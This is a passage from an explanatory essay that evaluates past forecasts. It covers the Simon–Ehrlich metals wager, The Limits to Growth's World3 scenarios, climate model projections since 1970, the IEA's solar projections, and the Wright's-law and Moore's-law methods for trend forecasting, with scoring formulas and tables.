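Pooley and Tupy extended the data to 2019 and measured prices in hours of work, dividing the price of the metals by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers. With these changes, Simon won slightly more than half of the bets. His share rose to about 70% when they also applied a clause in the original contract that cancelled the bet if the United States was at war when it ended.

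| Analysis | How it measured prices | Bets | Won by Ehrlich | Won by Simon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Adjusted for consumer prices | 99 of ten years | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Kiel and colleagues | Adjusted for consumer prices | 84 of 25 years | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| HumanProgress | Hours of work | 110 of ten years | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| HumanProgress, without wars | Hours of work | 73 of ten years | 30.1% | 69.9% |
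| Our World in Data | Adjusted for consumer prices | Each metal separately, by decade | About half | About half |

The choice of measure matters because wages rose much faster than other prices. Between 1900 and 2019 the dollar price of the basket rose about thirtyfold while blue-collar pay rose about 236-fold, so workers could buy the basket with 87% less work. Most of that drop reflects higher productivity throughout the economy and would appear for almost any product whose price had merely kept up with inflation. The measure is a fair test of whether people can afford metals but a less fair rerun of the bet, since both men had agreed to adjust for inflation. The war clause was in the contract, but Pooley and Tupy count the War on Terror as a war, which removes some of the years in which China's industrialization had pushed metal prices up.

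Changing the basket makes less difference for the original decade. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* finds that Simon would also have won from 1980 to 1990 with a basket of 42 commodities, so Ehrlich's choice of five metals does not fully explain his loss. But Emmett and Grabowski conclude that someone who took Ehrlich's side and chose the basket carefully, using information available in 1980, should have won more often than not.

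The result also depends on the end date. The Mackinac Center, another free-market think tank, describes an analysis in which Ehrlich would have won if the original bet had run until 2007 or 2011. With prices measured in hours of work, Simon would have won in every year up to 2015.

### Why one bet settles so little

The percentages in the table are less precise than they look because the bets overlap. A bet from 1900 to 1910 and one from 1901 to 1911 share nine of their ten years. The 109 years of data contain only ten non-overlapping decades, and if each decade's bet were a coin toss, Ehrlich would win at least six out of ten about 38% of the time. So his 62% success rate is weak evidence that metal prices tend to rise.

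A single year can also change the averages a lot. In Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski's 2009 working paper, the data ended in 2007 and Ehrlich's average return on ten-year bets was 10.5%. Adding 2008 raised it to 12.8%. That year added only one bet, bringing the total to 99, so the basket must have more than tripled in real value between 1998 and 2008.

The five metals are not five independent tests either. Recessions and oil prices affect all of them at once. If *n* prices have an average correlation of *ρ* with each other, they contain about as much information as

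*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent prices. With five metals and a correlation of 0.5, an assumed figure for illustration, this is only 1.7.

Bayes' theorem gives a rough idea of how much the result should have changed anyone's mind. Prices could fluctuate for a decade under either theory, so suppose that a fall by 1990 had a 70% chance under Simon's theory and a 40% chance under Ehrlich's. Someone who started out undecided should then have become about 64% confident in Simon's theory. The size of the fall might justify a little more confidence.

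The long-run record is better evidence. Our World in Data finds that inflation-adjusted prices of the five metals are similar to those in 1900, even though the world now produces about 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year. This supports Simon's claim that prices would not rise in the long run, but not the stronger claim that scarcity eventually makes materials cheaper than before, at least in inflation-adjusted dollars.

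### The same bet as a probability forecast

Ehrlich and Simon each chose a side, but neither stated how likely it was to win. A forecaster in 1980 could have started with the base rate in historical prices. The table uses Kiel and colleagues' 61.6% as that base rate, although it includes decades after 1980, and compares it with two more confident forecasts modeled on the views of Ehrlich and Simon. Lower scores are better.

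| Stated chance that the basket becomes dearer | Brier score for 1980–1990 | Average over all 99 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (Ehrlich's side) | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 61.6% (base rate) | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% (Simon's side) | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The forecast that did best in the actual bet would have done worst over the century. On average, confident forecasts for either side would have done worse than a coin toss. A forecaster using the base rate would have barely beaten one, even knowing that rate beforehand.

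A more useful forecast would also have included a range for how much prices might change. A forecaster might, for example, have given an 80% chance that the basket would be worth between $500 and $2,000 in 1990. It was actually worth $424, just below this range. Under the interval score, the forecaster would receive a penalty of 1,500 points for the width of the range and about 760 for the miss, or about 2,260 in total. A gloomier range of $1,000 to $3,000 would receive about 7,760. Separate forecasts for dozens of materials, at several dates, would have shown much more about forecasting skill than one payment in 1990, as long as the scoring allowed for prices moving together.

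### The bet Simon refused

Ehrlich did not think losing meant much. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says everything is fine as he passes the tenth floor. Meadows described a similar reaction from the climatologist Hugh Ellsaesser, who had bet NASA's James Hansen $100 that none of the years from 1990 to 1992 would be the hottest on record by three different measures. Hansen won within six months, and Ellsaesser said, "I think he lucked out."

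After Simon offered a rematch, Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed bets on 15 trends that they expected to get worse between 1994 and 2004, including carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, temperature, fish catches and the gap between rich and poor. Simon declined the bets, 11 of which he would have lost. He compared the offer to being asked to bet on the state of the running track when he had predicted that the athletes would run faster.

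Ehrlich would have done much better than in the first bet, but most of the trends were already under way. A forecaster who assumed they would all continue would have done just as well, so winning would have shown little skill. Simon's objection was also reasonable, since less firewood per person can mean people have switched to better fuels.

Legal Planet argues that Ehrlich was nevertheless right about a more important problem, the decline of clean air and a stable climate. Simon relied on rising prices to give people an incentive to find substitutes, but clean air and a stable climate have no market price. Ehrlich later admitted that he had not understood how powerfully markets could lower the price of metals. The distinction between goods with and without a market price is a good one, but it doesn't justify the main prediction of *The Population Bomb*, which was about food. Food has a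 market price, and farmers responded to demand.

Simon could be wrong about prices too. In 1996 he bet $1,000 that timber would become cheaper over the next five years, and a year later he paid up early because he no longer expected to win.

### What The Limits to Growth computed

One argument Meadows reported in 1991 was that prices are a poor measure of physical scarcity until a resource has nearly run out. On this view, Ehrlich should have bet on a physical measure, such as ore quality or the capital needed to produce a ton of metal. Capital requirements of this kind are central to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that Meadows wrote with three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems.

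The book's simplest calculation shows how quickly growth can use up a fixed stock. If known reserves would last *s* years at the present rate of use, and use grows by a fraction *r* each year, they will last

ln(1 + *rs*) / *r* years.

The Limits to Growth estimated that copper reserves would last 36 years at the rate of use at the time, but only 21 if use grew by 4.6% a year. Five times as much copper would last 180 years at the constant rate and 48 with that growth. The shorter figures were conditional forecasts, which assumed that nobody would find more ore and that growth would continue. The first assumption turned out to be badly wrong. Critics later treated these figures as failed predictions that metals would run out before 2000.

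The main results came from World3, a computer model that simulated the world from 1900 to 2100. It tracked population, industrial output, food, pollution and non-renewable resources, and calculated how each affected the others. In the model, factories produce goods, and some of those goods are used to build new factories, so output grows exponentially. As the best resources run out, industry has to use more of its capital to extract what is left. Eventually too little capital remains to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output then falls, and so do the supplies of fertilizer and medical care that depend on it. Population keeps growing for a while because births respond slowly, and then the death rate rises.

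This was the "standard run", which assumed no major change in how the world worked. In another run the modellers doubled the resources, and pollution caused the collapse instead. Only runs that combined new technology with deliberate limits on population and industrial growth avoided a collapse before 2100.

Meadows and her colleagues called these runs scenarios because each showed what would follow from a set of assumptions, and they did not claim to know which would hold. They left the numbers off the vertical axes of their graphs to discourage people from reading exact values. But they also concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the "most probable result" would be a sudden decline in population and industry. This conclusion is a vague forecast with a deadline of 2072.

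### Fifty years of data

Mullins counted two successes out of three for *The Limits to Growth*, but this is weak evidence about the book. *Mankind at the Turning Point*, another book for the Club of Rome, also had two out of three. Checking claims separately also misses the main argument of *The Limits to Growth*, which was about the shape of the curves.

Other researchers have compared the curves themselves with data. In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner found that from 1970 to 2000 the world had followed the standard run more closely than the runs with better technology or deliberate limits. Gaya Herrington, a sustainability researcher, repeated the comparison in 2021 with newer data and a later version of the model. Two runs fit these data better than the standard run. One assumed doubled resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumed rapid technological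 progress and ends in a decline in output without a collapse.

In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit the historical data better. The recalibrated model still overshot and collapsed, though most of the peaks were somewhat higher and came a few years later. This shows that a collapse is compatible with the data, but it is not an independent test, because Nebel and colleagues chose the parameters to fit those same data and kept the structure that produces the collapse. They warned that the model's equations are reliable only while the curves are rising, since a society in decline would probably reorganize itself.

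Economists have objected to that structure since the 1970s. In Simon's theory, scarcity leads people to look for substitutes because prices rise. World3 has no prices, so this doesn't happen automatically, and the modellers add better technology by hand as a separate scenario. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for work on the economics of climate change, argued that steady technological progress could prevent the collapse. The model's defenders can reply that prices did not stop carbon dioxide from accumulating. Turner and Herrington used carbon dioxide to represent pollution, but "pollution" in World3 is an abstract quantity that harms health and crops, and it is unclear how well carbon dioxide corresponds to it.

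The greatest difficulty is timing, because the scenarios are similar up to about 2020. Population, food and industrial output all rise in most of them, and Herrington notes that the differences between them were often still small. A simple extension of the trends from 1970 would also have fitted much of the data, and it would have predicted no collapse. The model can beat that baseline only if there is a downturn, which it places mostly after the years tested so far.

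An older population forecast shows how misleading a good fit can be. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to historical estimates of the world's population:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, which makes the predicted population infinite. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) revisited the forecast a month before that date. The forecast was still close thirty years after publication, giving 5.0 billion people for 1990 when there were about 5.3 billion. For 2020 it gives almost 27 billion, more than three times the real figure.

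## Climate model projections since 1970

Climate projections, like the runs of World3, are conditional forecasts. A climate model can't predict how much coal people will burn, so researchers supply a path for carbon dioxide, methane and the other influences on the Earth's energy balance, and the model computes how much the planet warms.

Climate scientists call these influences forcings and measure them in watts per square metre. With a forcing of one watt, the Earth takes in one watt per square metre more than it gives off, until it has warmed enough to restore the balance. Over a few decades,

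warming ≈ (warming per unit of forcing) × (change in forcing)

A warming projection depends on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and how much of them is emitted. The response depends on physics, such as how clouds change and how fast the ocean takes up heat. Emissions depend mostly on people, including how many there are, what they burn and how cheap clean energy becomes. An error in either factor can make a projection wrong, but a projection can also be right because two errors cancel.

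In the comments on Gavin Schmidt's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), one reader compared this to a doctor who estimates a patient's cancer risk from smoking zero, one or two packs a day. If the patient smokes a pack and a half, none of the three estimates applies, but the doctor may still have been right about how smoking affects the risk.

### Seventeen projections and two tests

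Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched for early model projections published with both a temperature path and the assumed forcings. They found 14 in 11 papers from 1970 to 1993. They added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, the last of which appeared in 2001. They left the 2007 report out of the main analysis because ten years of data were too few to support strong conclusions.

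They compared each projection only with temperatures recorded after its publication, up to 2017 at the latest. The modellers therefore could not have fitted their projections to the test data the way Nebel and colleagues fitted World3.

One test compares the projected and observed rates of warming. The other compares warming per unit of forcing, which Hausfather and colleagues convert into the warming to expect by the time carbon dioxide has doubled:

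implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in human-caused forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre. If the temperature rose by 0.5°C while the forcing rose by 1 watt per square metre, the implied warming from a doubling would be 1.85°C.

A projection passes either test if the 95% interval for its difference from observations includes zero. Hausfather and colleagues also calculate skill against a forecast of no change. For straight-line trends, their score amounts to

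skill = 1 − |projected trend − observed trend| / |observed trend|

A projection that is 20% too high or too low has a skill of 0.8, and one that is more than twice the observed trend has negative skill.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming over time, while four projected too much warming and three too little. Fourteen were consistent with observations on warming per unit of forcing.

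The successful forecasts of the 1970s are impressive because a forecaster who extended the recent trend would have missed the warming. Scientists at the time thought the world had been cooling for decades. John Sawyer of the UK's Met Office nevertheless forecast in 1972 that it would warm by 0.6°C between 1969 and 2000, as Carbon Brief's *How well have climate models projected global warming* recounts. In 1975 the geochemist Wally Broecker predicted that the cooling would give way to "a pronounced warming" within a decade or so. RealClimate (2010) credits his paper with the first scientific use of the term "global warming".

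Some projections were also accurate partly by luck. Most models of the 1970s included no greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. They also ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which made the response too large. These errors cancelled almost completely in J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection, so it did very well on warming over time but failed on warming per unit of forcing. Broecker later published an article called *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons*.

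The worst projection, published by Rasool and Schneider in 1971, left out some of the physics of how the atmosphere absorbs heat. Schneider pointed out the problem in 1975 and published a far more accurate calculation with Starley Thompson in 1981. The table gives skill scores for ten of the projections, including one by the economist William Nordhaus and three by James Hansen of NASA. "Too high" and "too low" mark projections that failed a test.

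| Projection | Years tested | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 (too high) |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 (too low) | 0.42 (too low) |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Broecker, 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | 1977–2017 | 0.67 (too high) | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 (too high) | 0.81 |
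| Hansen, 1988, scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 (too high) | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 (too low) | 0.28 (too high) |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Third IPCC report, 2001 | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Adjusting for forcing turned five failures into passes, but it also turned Mitchell's pass into a failure. The average skill of the 17 projections was 0.69 both with and without the adjustment, which suggests that the adjustment is not just a way of excusing failures.

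### Hansen's 1988 projection

Hansen's projection became famous because it featured in testimony to the US Congress in 1988. It had three scenarios. Scenario A deliberately put emissions on the high side, scenario C assumed drastic cuts, and Hansen and colleagues called scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

From 1988 to 2017, scenario B projected about 54% more warming than occurred, and it failed the test of warming over time. The formula above gives it a skill of 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, close to the published 0.48.

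The forcings in scenario B also rose 27% faster than the real ones, mainly because Hansen's group had assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a family of gases that includes older refrigerants. Dividing one ratio by the other gives the error in the model's response:

1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21

Scenario B's warming per unit of forcing was about 21% too high, giving a skill score of 0.79. The error is within the uncertainty of the observations, so the scenario passed this test.

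Hausfather and colleagues attribute much of the excess warming to the forcings. Skeptical Science's *Comparing Global Temperature Predictions* attributes it mainly to the physics, because in Hansen's model a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warmed the world by 4.2°C, compared with a best estimate today of 3°C. Based on the arithmetic, both explanations seem to matter, with the forcings contributing slightly more. Part of the remaining 21% may arise because the models give air temperatures everywhere, while the observed records use water temperatures over the sea. This difference alone makes model trends look about 7% too high.

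The adjustment works less well for the other two scenarios. In scenario A, the forcings rose 97% too fast and the warming was about 62% too high, so warming per unit of forcing was about 18% too low. In scenario C, the forcings stayed roughly constant after 2000, and warming per unit of forcing was about 70% too high. All three scenarios used the same model, so their results should agree if the adjustment isolated the model's physics. They differ because the ocean warms slowly, which makes temperature lag when forcing rises quickly and keep rising for years after forcing levels off. The adjustment is most reliable when the assumed forcing path is close to the real one, as it was for scenario B.

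The result also depends on the dates compared. RealClimate (2007) argued for starting in 1984, when Hansen's assumed forcings replaced measured ones. From 1984 to 2020, the Earth warmed by 0.21°C per decade, compared with 0.28°C in scenario B, so the projected rate was only a third too high. But four of those years had already passed when Hansen published.

Roger Pielke Jr., a policy researcher at the University of Colorado, replied to Schmidt that it had long been obvious that "the Hansen forecasts ran hot". Pielke did not blame Hansen for failing to foresee emissions, but he thought the three scenarios should have bracketed what happened, and judged in 2008 that they had not. By 2017 observed warming lay between scenarios B and C. Pielke is right that scenario B projected far too much warming for 2017. Hansen's model was considerably better at projecting the warming per unit of forcing,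 which is needed to estimate how much difference a cut in emissions would make.

### How much 14 out of 17 shows

A projection passes if the data can't show it is wrong, so short and noisy records make passing easier. The projection in the third IPCC report passed both tests, but after 16 years its skill score for warming over time could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 0.98.

The 17 projections are also far from independent. They all concern the same planet over overlapping decades, and three of them come from a single model. If an unknown natural cycle had warmed the Earth after 1975, it would have made nearly all of them look more accurate.

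"No change" is also an easy baseline to beat once warming is under way. A guess in 1988 that the world would warm at half the rate it did would have had a skill of 0.50, slightly better than scenario B. For the projections of the 1990s, Siegert's advice implies that a fairer baseline would be the trend of the previous twenty years. Hausfather and colleagues did not include that comparison.

Scientists at the oil company Exxon made similar projections. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes tested them by much the same methods in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They found that 63% to 83% of the projections company scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 were consistent with later warming, depending on the test. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the average skill was about 0.72.

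Exxon had a commercial interest in low estimates of future warming and publicly stressed the uncertainty of climate models, so its results are good evidence that the projections did not depend on pessimism. They are weaker as independent support for the physics, because Exxon's scientists worked from the same published research as everyone else and some of the projections they recorded were other people's.

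### Five verdicts on the first IPCC report

Evaluators have graded the IPCC's 1990 report very differently. Mullins counted only 4 successes among its 15 forecasts. The study gives this as 6.7%, but 4 out of 15 is 27%, and the study's overall total of 152 successes is correct only if the count of 4 is right. Mullins classified eight of the forecasts as summaries of existing sources, of which one succeeded, and the other seven as scenarios, of which three succeeded. None counted as a model forecast, although a simple climate model had produced the report's warming curves. The low score therefore did not affect the success rate Mullins gave for models.

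Mullins's 30% rule makes no allowance for emissions that differed from the assumed path. For example, a 1990 forecast of 0.6°C of warming by 2010 would pass only if warming reached 0.6°C between 2004 and 2016. At about 0.2°C per decade, warming would have reached that level around 2020, so the forecast would fail even if its error came entirely from its emissions assumptions.

The verdict also depends on which of the report's projections is graded. David Friedman's *Have Past IPCC Temperature Projections/Predictions Been Accurate?* uses the headline projection, the one an ordinary reader would remember. It was for warming of about 0.3°C per decade over the next century if emissions continued as usual, with a range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C. That implies 0.4°C to 1.0°C over twenty years. The report also estimated a rise of 0.7°C to 1.5°C by 2030. An assessment covered in 2012 by The Herald, a Scottish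 newspaper, took half of this, 0.35°C to 0.75°C, as the forecast for 2010. The actual rise was 0.35°C or 0.39°C, depending on the method. This was just below the first range and at the bottom of the second, which the newspaper described as "surprisingly accurate".

Hausfather and colleagues found that the report's warming projection passed both of their tests. The projected warming over time was about 37% too high (a skill score of 0.63). The projected forcings rose 55% too fast, a larger error than the one in warming, so warming per unit of forcing was slightly too low (a skill score of 0.86). Zaragoza Comendador (2020) attributes the excess forcing to overestimates of carbon dioxide, methane and the gases that the Montreal Protocol restricts. In the report's main scenario, carbon dioxide rose about 25% more from 1990 to 2018 than it did in reality.

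So the model was good, but it was run on a poor emissions path. Readers who took that path as a prediction have a fair complaint, because the IPCC had called it "Business-as-Usual". Their complaint is about the economic and political assumptions behind the scenario, though, and gives little reason to distrust the calculation of warming.

### Sea ice, sea level and regional change

Average global temperature is relatively easy to project because local errors partly cancel. Projections of other quantities have been less accurate. In 2007 Julienne Stroeve and colleagues compared Arctic sea ice with the models prepared for that year's IPCC report. From 1953 to 2006, September ice cover had shrunk by about 7.8% per decade, roughly three times the models' average of 2.5%.

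According to Zaragoza Comendador, the 1990 report projected too much sea level rise, again partly because of its emissions path. Later reports projected too little. Rahmstorf and colleagues found in 2012 that satellites had measured a rise of about 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, while the IPCC's best estimate for the same years was 2.0. The temperature projections for this period were about right, which suggests that the error was in how the models calculated the ice melt and expansion of seawater caused by warming.

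Regional climate is even harder to project. A 2019 review, *Taking climate model evaluation to the next level*, lists errors that many models share, including an Amazon that is too dry, eastern tropical oceans that are too warm, and a second band of heavy rain in the tropical Pacific that does not exist. These errors concern the present climate, so they don't directly measure how well the models predict change, but they are a good reason to trust local rainfall projections for Brazil less than projections of global average temperature.

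### Predictions of catastrophe and of no warming

Public figures often went well beyond the models. In December 2009 Al Gore, the former US vice president, told the Copenhagen climate conference that some models suggested a 75% chance of an ice-free Arctic Ocean in summer within five to seven years. The ocean was not ice-free by 2016, and about 3.4 million square kilometres of ice remained even at the record low of September 2012. The forecast's Brier score is 0.56. Mainstream models, by contrast, underestimated how fast the ice would melt.

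Some people who expected no warming also made testable predictions. Two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, expected the Sun to become less active, so in 2005 they bet the British climate modeller James Annan $10,000 that the world would be cooler in 2012–2017 than in 1998–2003. The later years were clearly warmer.

Researchers who study forecasting raised a more methodical challenge. *Global Warming Forecasts by Scientists versus Scientific Forecasts* (2007) checked the IPCC's procedures against a list of forecasting principles and concluded that its forecasts were not a good basis for policy. This judgment concerned the IPCC's methods and left open whether its forecasts would turn out to be accurate.

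A later paper in the same line of research, *Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change*, reports that six simple, inexpensive statistical methods, which extended past temperatures without any physics, had beaten the IPCC's business-as-usual projections over the 20 years to 2007. Their forecasts of future warming averaged 0.07°C per decade, against the IPCC's 0.30°C. If we take the 0.21°C per decade observed from 1984 to 2020 as a rough yardstick, the statistical trend has a skill of 0.33 and the IPCC's has 0.57. The statistical methods did well for a while because warming was slower than the IPCC projected, but their forecast was too low by more than the IPCC's was too high.

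These critics also applied the IPCC's warming rate of 0.3°C per decade to the years from 1851 to 1975 and found errors more than seven times as large as those from assuming no change in temperature. That comparison ignores the fact that the IPCC gave the rate for a century of rapidly growing emissions. Emissions before 1975 were much lower.

A slowdown in warming early this century gave sceptics their best argument. Oxford Martin School's *It's time we sorted out climate 'blips'* describes a test of a climate forecast from 1999. Unusually, it also states that the model would be wrong if temperatures stayed stable until 2026, which they did not.

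### The heat since 2023

Debate has since shifted to whether the models project too little warming. The World Meteorological Organization put 2023 at about 1.45°C above the average for 1850–1900 and 2024 at about 1.55°C, each a record at the time. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, explains some of the jump. But 2023 was hotter than most climate scientists had expected, and Schmidt wrote in 2024 that the models could not account for it.

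In February 2025 Hansen and colleagues argued that global warming had accelerated, and attributed the acceleration to two causes. Shipping rules that took effect in 2020 had cut sulphur pollution, which reflects sunlight and had been hiding some of the warming. Hansen's group also thought the climate was considerably more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the IPCC's best estimate. Other climate scientists, including Michael Mann, replied that temperatures were still within the range of model projections.

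A projection can go wrong because of its inputs or its physics, and Hansen's two reasons for the extra heat correspond to these errors. If cleaner ships explain the heat, the modellers used the wrong inputs, and the same models should do well with the right ones. If the climate is more sensitive than the modellers assumed, the physics needs revising, and projections for the rest of the century are too low even if their emissions figures are exactly right.

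Measuring warming per unit of forcing could in principle settle the question, but pollution particles are the least certain part of the forcing. If past pollution had a larger cooling effect than scientists thought, total forcing rose less than they estimated and each unit of it caused more warming. A few hot years are also a very short record. Hausfather and colleagues thought ten years too few to judge the 2007 projection.

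## Solar panels and other energy technologies: experts against trend lines

The emissions paths that climate modellers use depend partly on how cheap clean energy becomes. To predict its cost, some forecasters ask specialists or build economic models on specialists' assumptions. Others measure how fast the cost has been falling and extend the trend. Extending the trend was much more accurate for solar panels, but solar is also the example that advocates of that method prefer to cite.

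### Twenty-five years of solar projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the *World Energy Outlook*, which energy ministries and companies read every year. In 2000, the agency projected that total world solar capacity would reach 18 gigawatts (GW) by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. The world added more than 30 times that amount in 2025 alone, according to agency figures reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

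| Published | IEA projection for solar | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 GW in total by 2020 | 605 GW added in 2025 alone |
| 2018 | Annual additions falling to 90 GW by 2035 | 605 GW added in 2025 |
| October 2025 | Almost 600 GW added in 2025, just over 500 GW in 2026, nearly 700 GW in 2030 | 605 GW added in 2025 |
| November 2025 | An average of 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035, depending on the scenario | Not yet known |
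| November 2026 | 3,600 GW added from 2026 to 2031 | Not yet known |

The 2018 figure comes from the agency's central scenario, which pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) describes. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra drew a chart of these projections that became famous among energy analysts. Jonathan Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains the chart's pattern. Each edition projected that annual installations would stay at about their current level. A year later installations had grown, so the IEA raised the starting point and drew another flat line.

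A flat line is the "no change" baseline, so these projections had roughly zero skill against it. The agency did much better on total energy demand. A study of every Outlook from 1993 to 2022, covered by pv magazine, found those projections largely accurate. Demand changes slowly, so projecting little change works well.

### Scenarios or forecasts?

The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. The central scenario showed what would happen under the policies that governments had adopted or announced, and governments kept adopting more. In pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), Hoekstra complained that the agency used this distinction to explain every error and would not let outsiders see how its model worked.

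The reply has some merit, since a projection that depends on policy is a conditional forecast, like Hansen's 1988 scenarios. But if policy were the whole explanation, the scenarios with the strongest climate policies should have been about right. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared solar costs with the IEA's projections from those scenarios and found that the projected costs were still consistently too high.

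The agency also publishes market reports that it does call forecasts, and these had the same problem. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that the agency raised its growth forecast for wind and solar by another 25% in 2021. The new figure for that year was nearly 40% higher than the one from May 2020, though the pandemic explains some of the earlier caution. By the end of 2022 its renewables forecast had grown by 76% in two years (Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*). The direction of a good forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable, so a long run of upward revisions suggests that the earlier forecasts left out something the agency could have known.

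In October 2025 the IEA made a rare downward revision, cutting its renewables growth forecast for 2025 to 2030 by 5%, mainly because of solar (pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025). Its forecast of almost 600 GW of new solar in 2025 (TaiyangNews' *IEA: Solar PV To Drive 80% Of Renewables Growth By 2030*) was nearly exact, but it was made with less than three months of the year left. The longer-range Outlook that followed projected average additions of 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035 (TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*).

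*IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports the agency's newest forecast, which is 3,600 GW between 2026 and 2031. If that period covers six full years, the average is 600 GW a year, almost exactly what the world added in 2025. The agency is therefore again forecasting flat annual additions. It could be right this time, since every market stops growing eventually, but its record is a reason for doubt. *"Reality keeps surprising the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth* (Hannam, 2026) describes a book published this autumn that still charts the agency's underestimates.

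### Moore's law and Wright's law

The trend forecasters mostly use one of two rules. Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

cost after *t* years = cost today × e^(*μt*)

The drift *μ* is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. With a drift of −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year and halves in seven years.

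Wright's law comes from a 1936 paper by T. P. Wright on the cost of aeroplanes. Here the cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made:

cost = *a* × (cumulative output)^(−*w*)

Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). If *w* is 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by 20%, so a product that costs $100 now will cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51 after three.

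When cumulative output grows at a steady exponential rate *g*, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with a drift of −*wg*. Solar power has roughly followed this pattern. Way and colleagues estimate that solar energy grew 44% a year over three decades, doubling about every 23 months. With a drift of −0.10, the cost fell by about 17% per doubling.

It is therefore hard to tell from past data which rule is better. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both on 62 technologies and found that they performed almost equally well. The rules give different forecasts if output growth slows. Under Moore's law the cost keeps falling anyway, so a government can wait for solar panels to become cheap. Wright's law ties the fall in cost to production, so someone has to buy panels while they are still expensive.

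Wright's law seems more sensible, but the correlation behind it doesn't prove that production lowers costs. Cheaper panels sell better, so lower costs must also increase production. A forecast from Wright's law also depends on an estimate of future production.

### How wrong a trend line can be

A line extended on a graph gives one number for each year and no probability. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2016, worked out how much error to expect. They treat the logarithm of the cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

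*y* next year = *y* this year + *μ* + shock

The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of *s*. If a shortage of silicon makes panels 20% more expensive, someone who fits a straight line through all the past data expects the price to return to the line. In a random walk, the increase is permanent, so the forecast starts from the new, higher price.

To predict the cost *T* years ahead, the forecaster averages the yearly changes over the past *m* years and assumes that this average will continue. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

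- The *T* future shocks add up. Each has a variance of *s*², so together they contribute *s*²*T*.
- The estimated drift is slightly off. An average of *m* changes has a variance of *s*²/*m*, and the mistake repeats every year for *T* years, which contributes *s*²*T*²/*m*.

The past shocks that distort the drift are independent of the future ones, so the variances add:

forecast variance = *s*²(*T* + *T*²/*m*)

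For a technology with a drift of −0.10, *s* = 0.15 and 20 years of past changes, the median forecast ten years ahead is e^(−1), or 37% of today's cost. The variance of the logarithm of cost is 0.0225 × (10 + 5) = 0.3375, so the standard deviation is 0.58. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations, or 1.14, on either side of −1, which corresponds to about 12% to 115% of today's cost.

These are roughly the drift and volatility of solar panel prices. Solar panels are one of the steadier successes in technology, but a calibrated range for their price ten years ahead still includes the possibility of an increase.

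### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at a past date and comparing it with what happened. Their 53 technologies ranged from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene, milk and Japanese beer. They estimated the drift from only the five most recent yearly changes, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

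The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The simplest version of the formula ignores the fact that good and bad years tend to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for the correlation between neighbouring years and set it to 0.63, the predicted and actual errors matched well at nearly every horizon.

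The table applies both versions to the same example.

| Horizon and version | Median cost | 95% range | Chance of costing more than today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, independent shocks | 37% | 12% to 115% | 4% |
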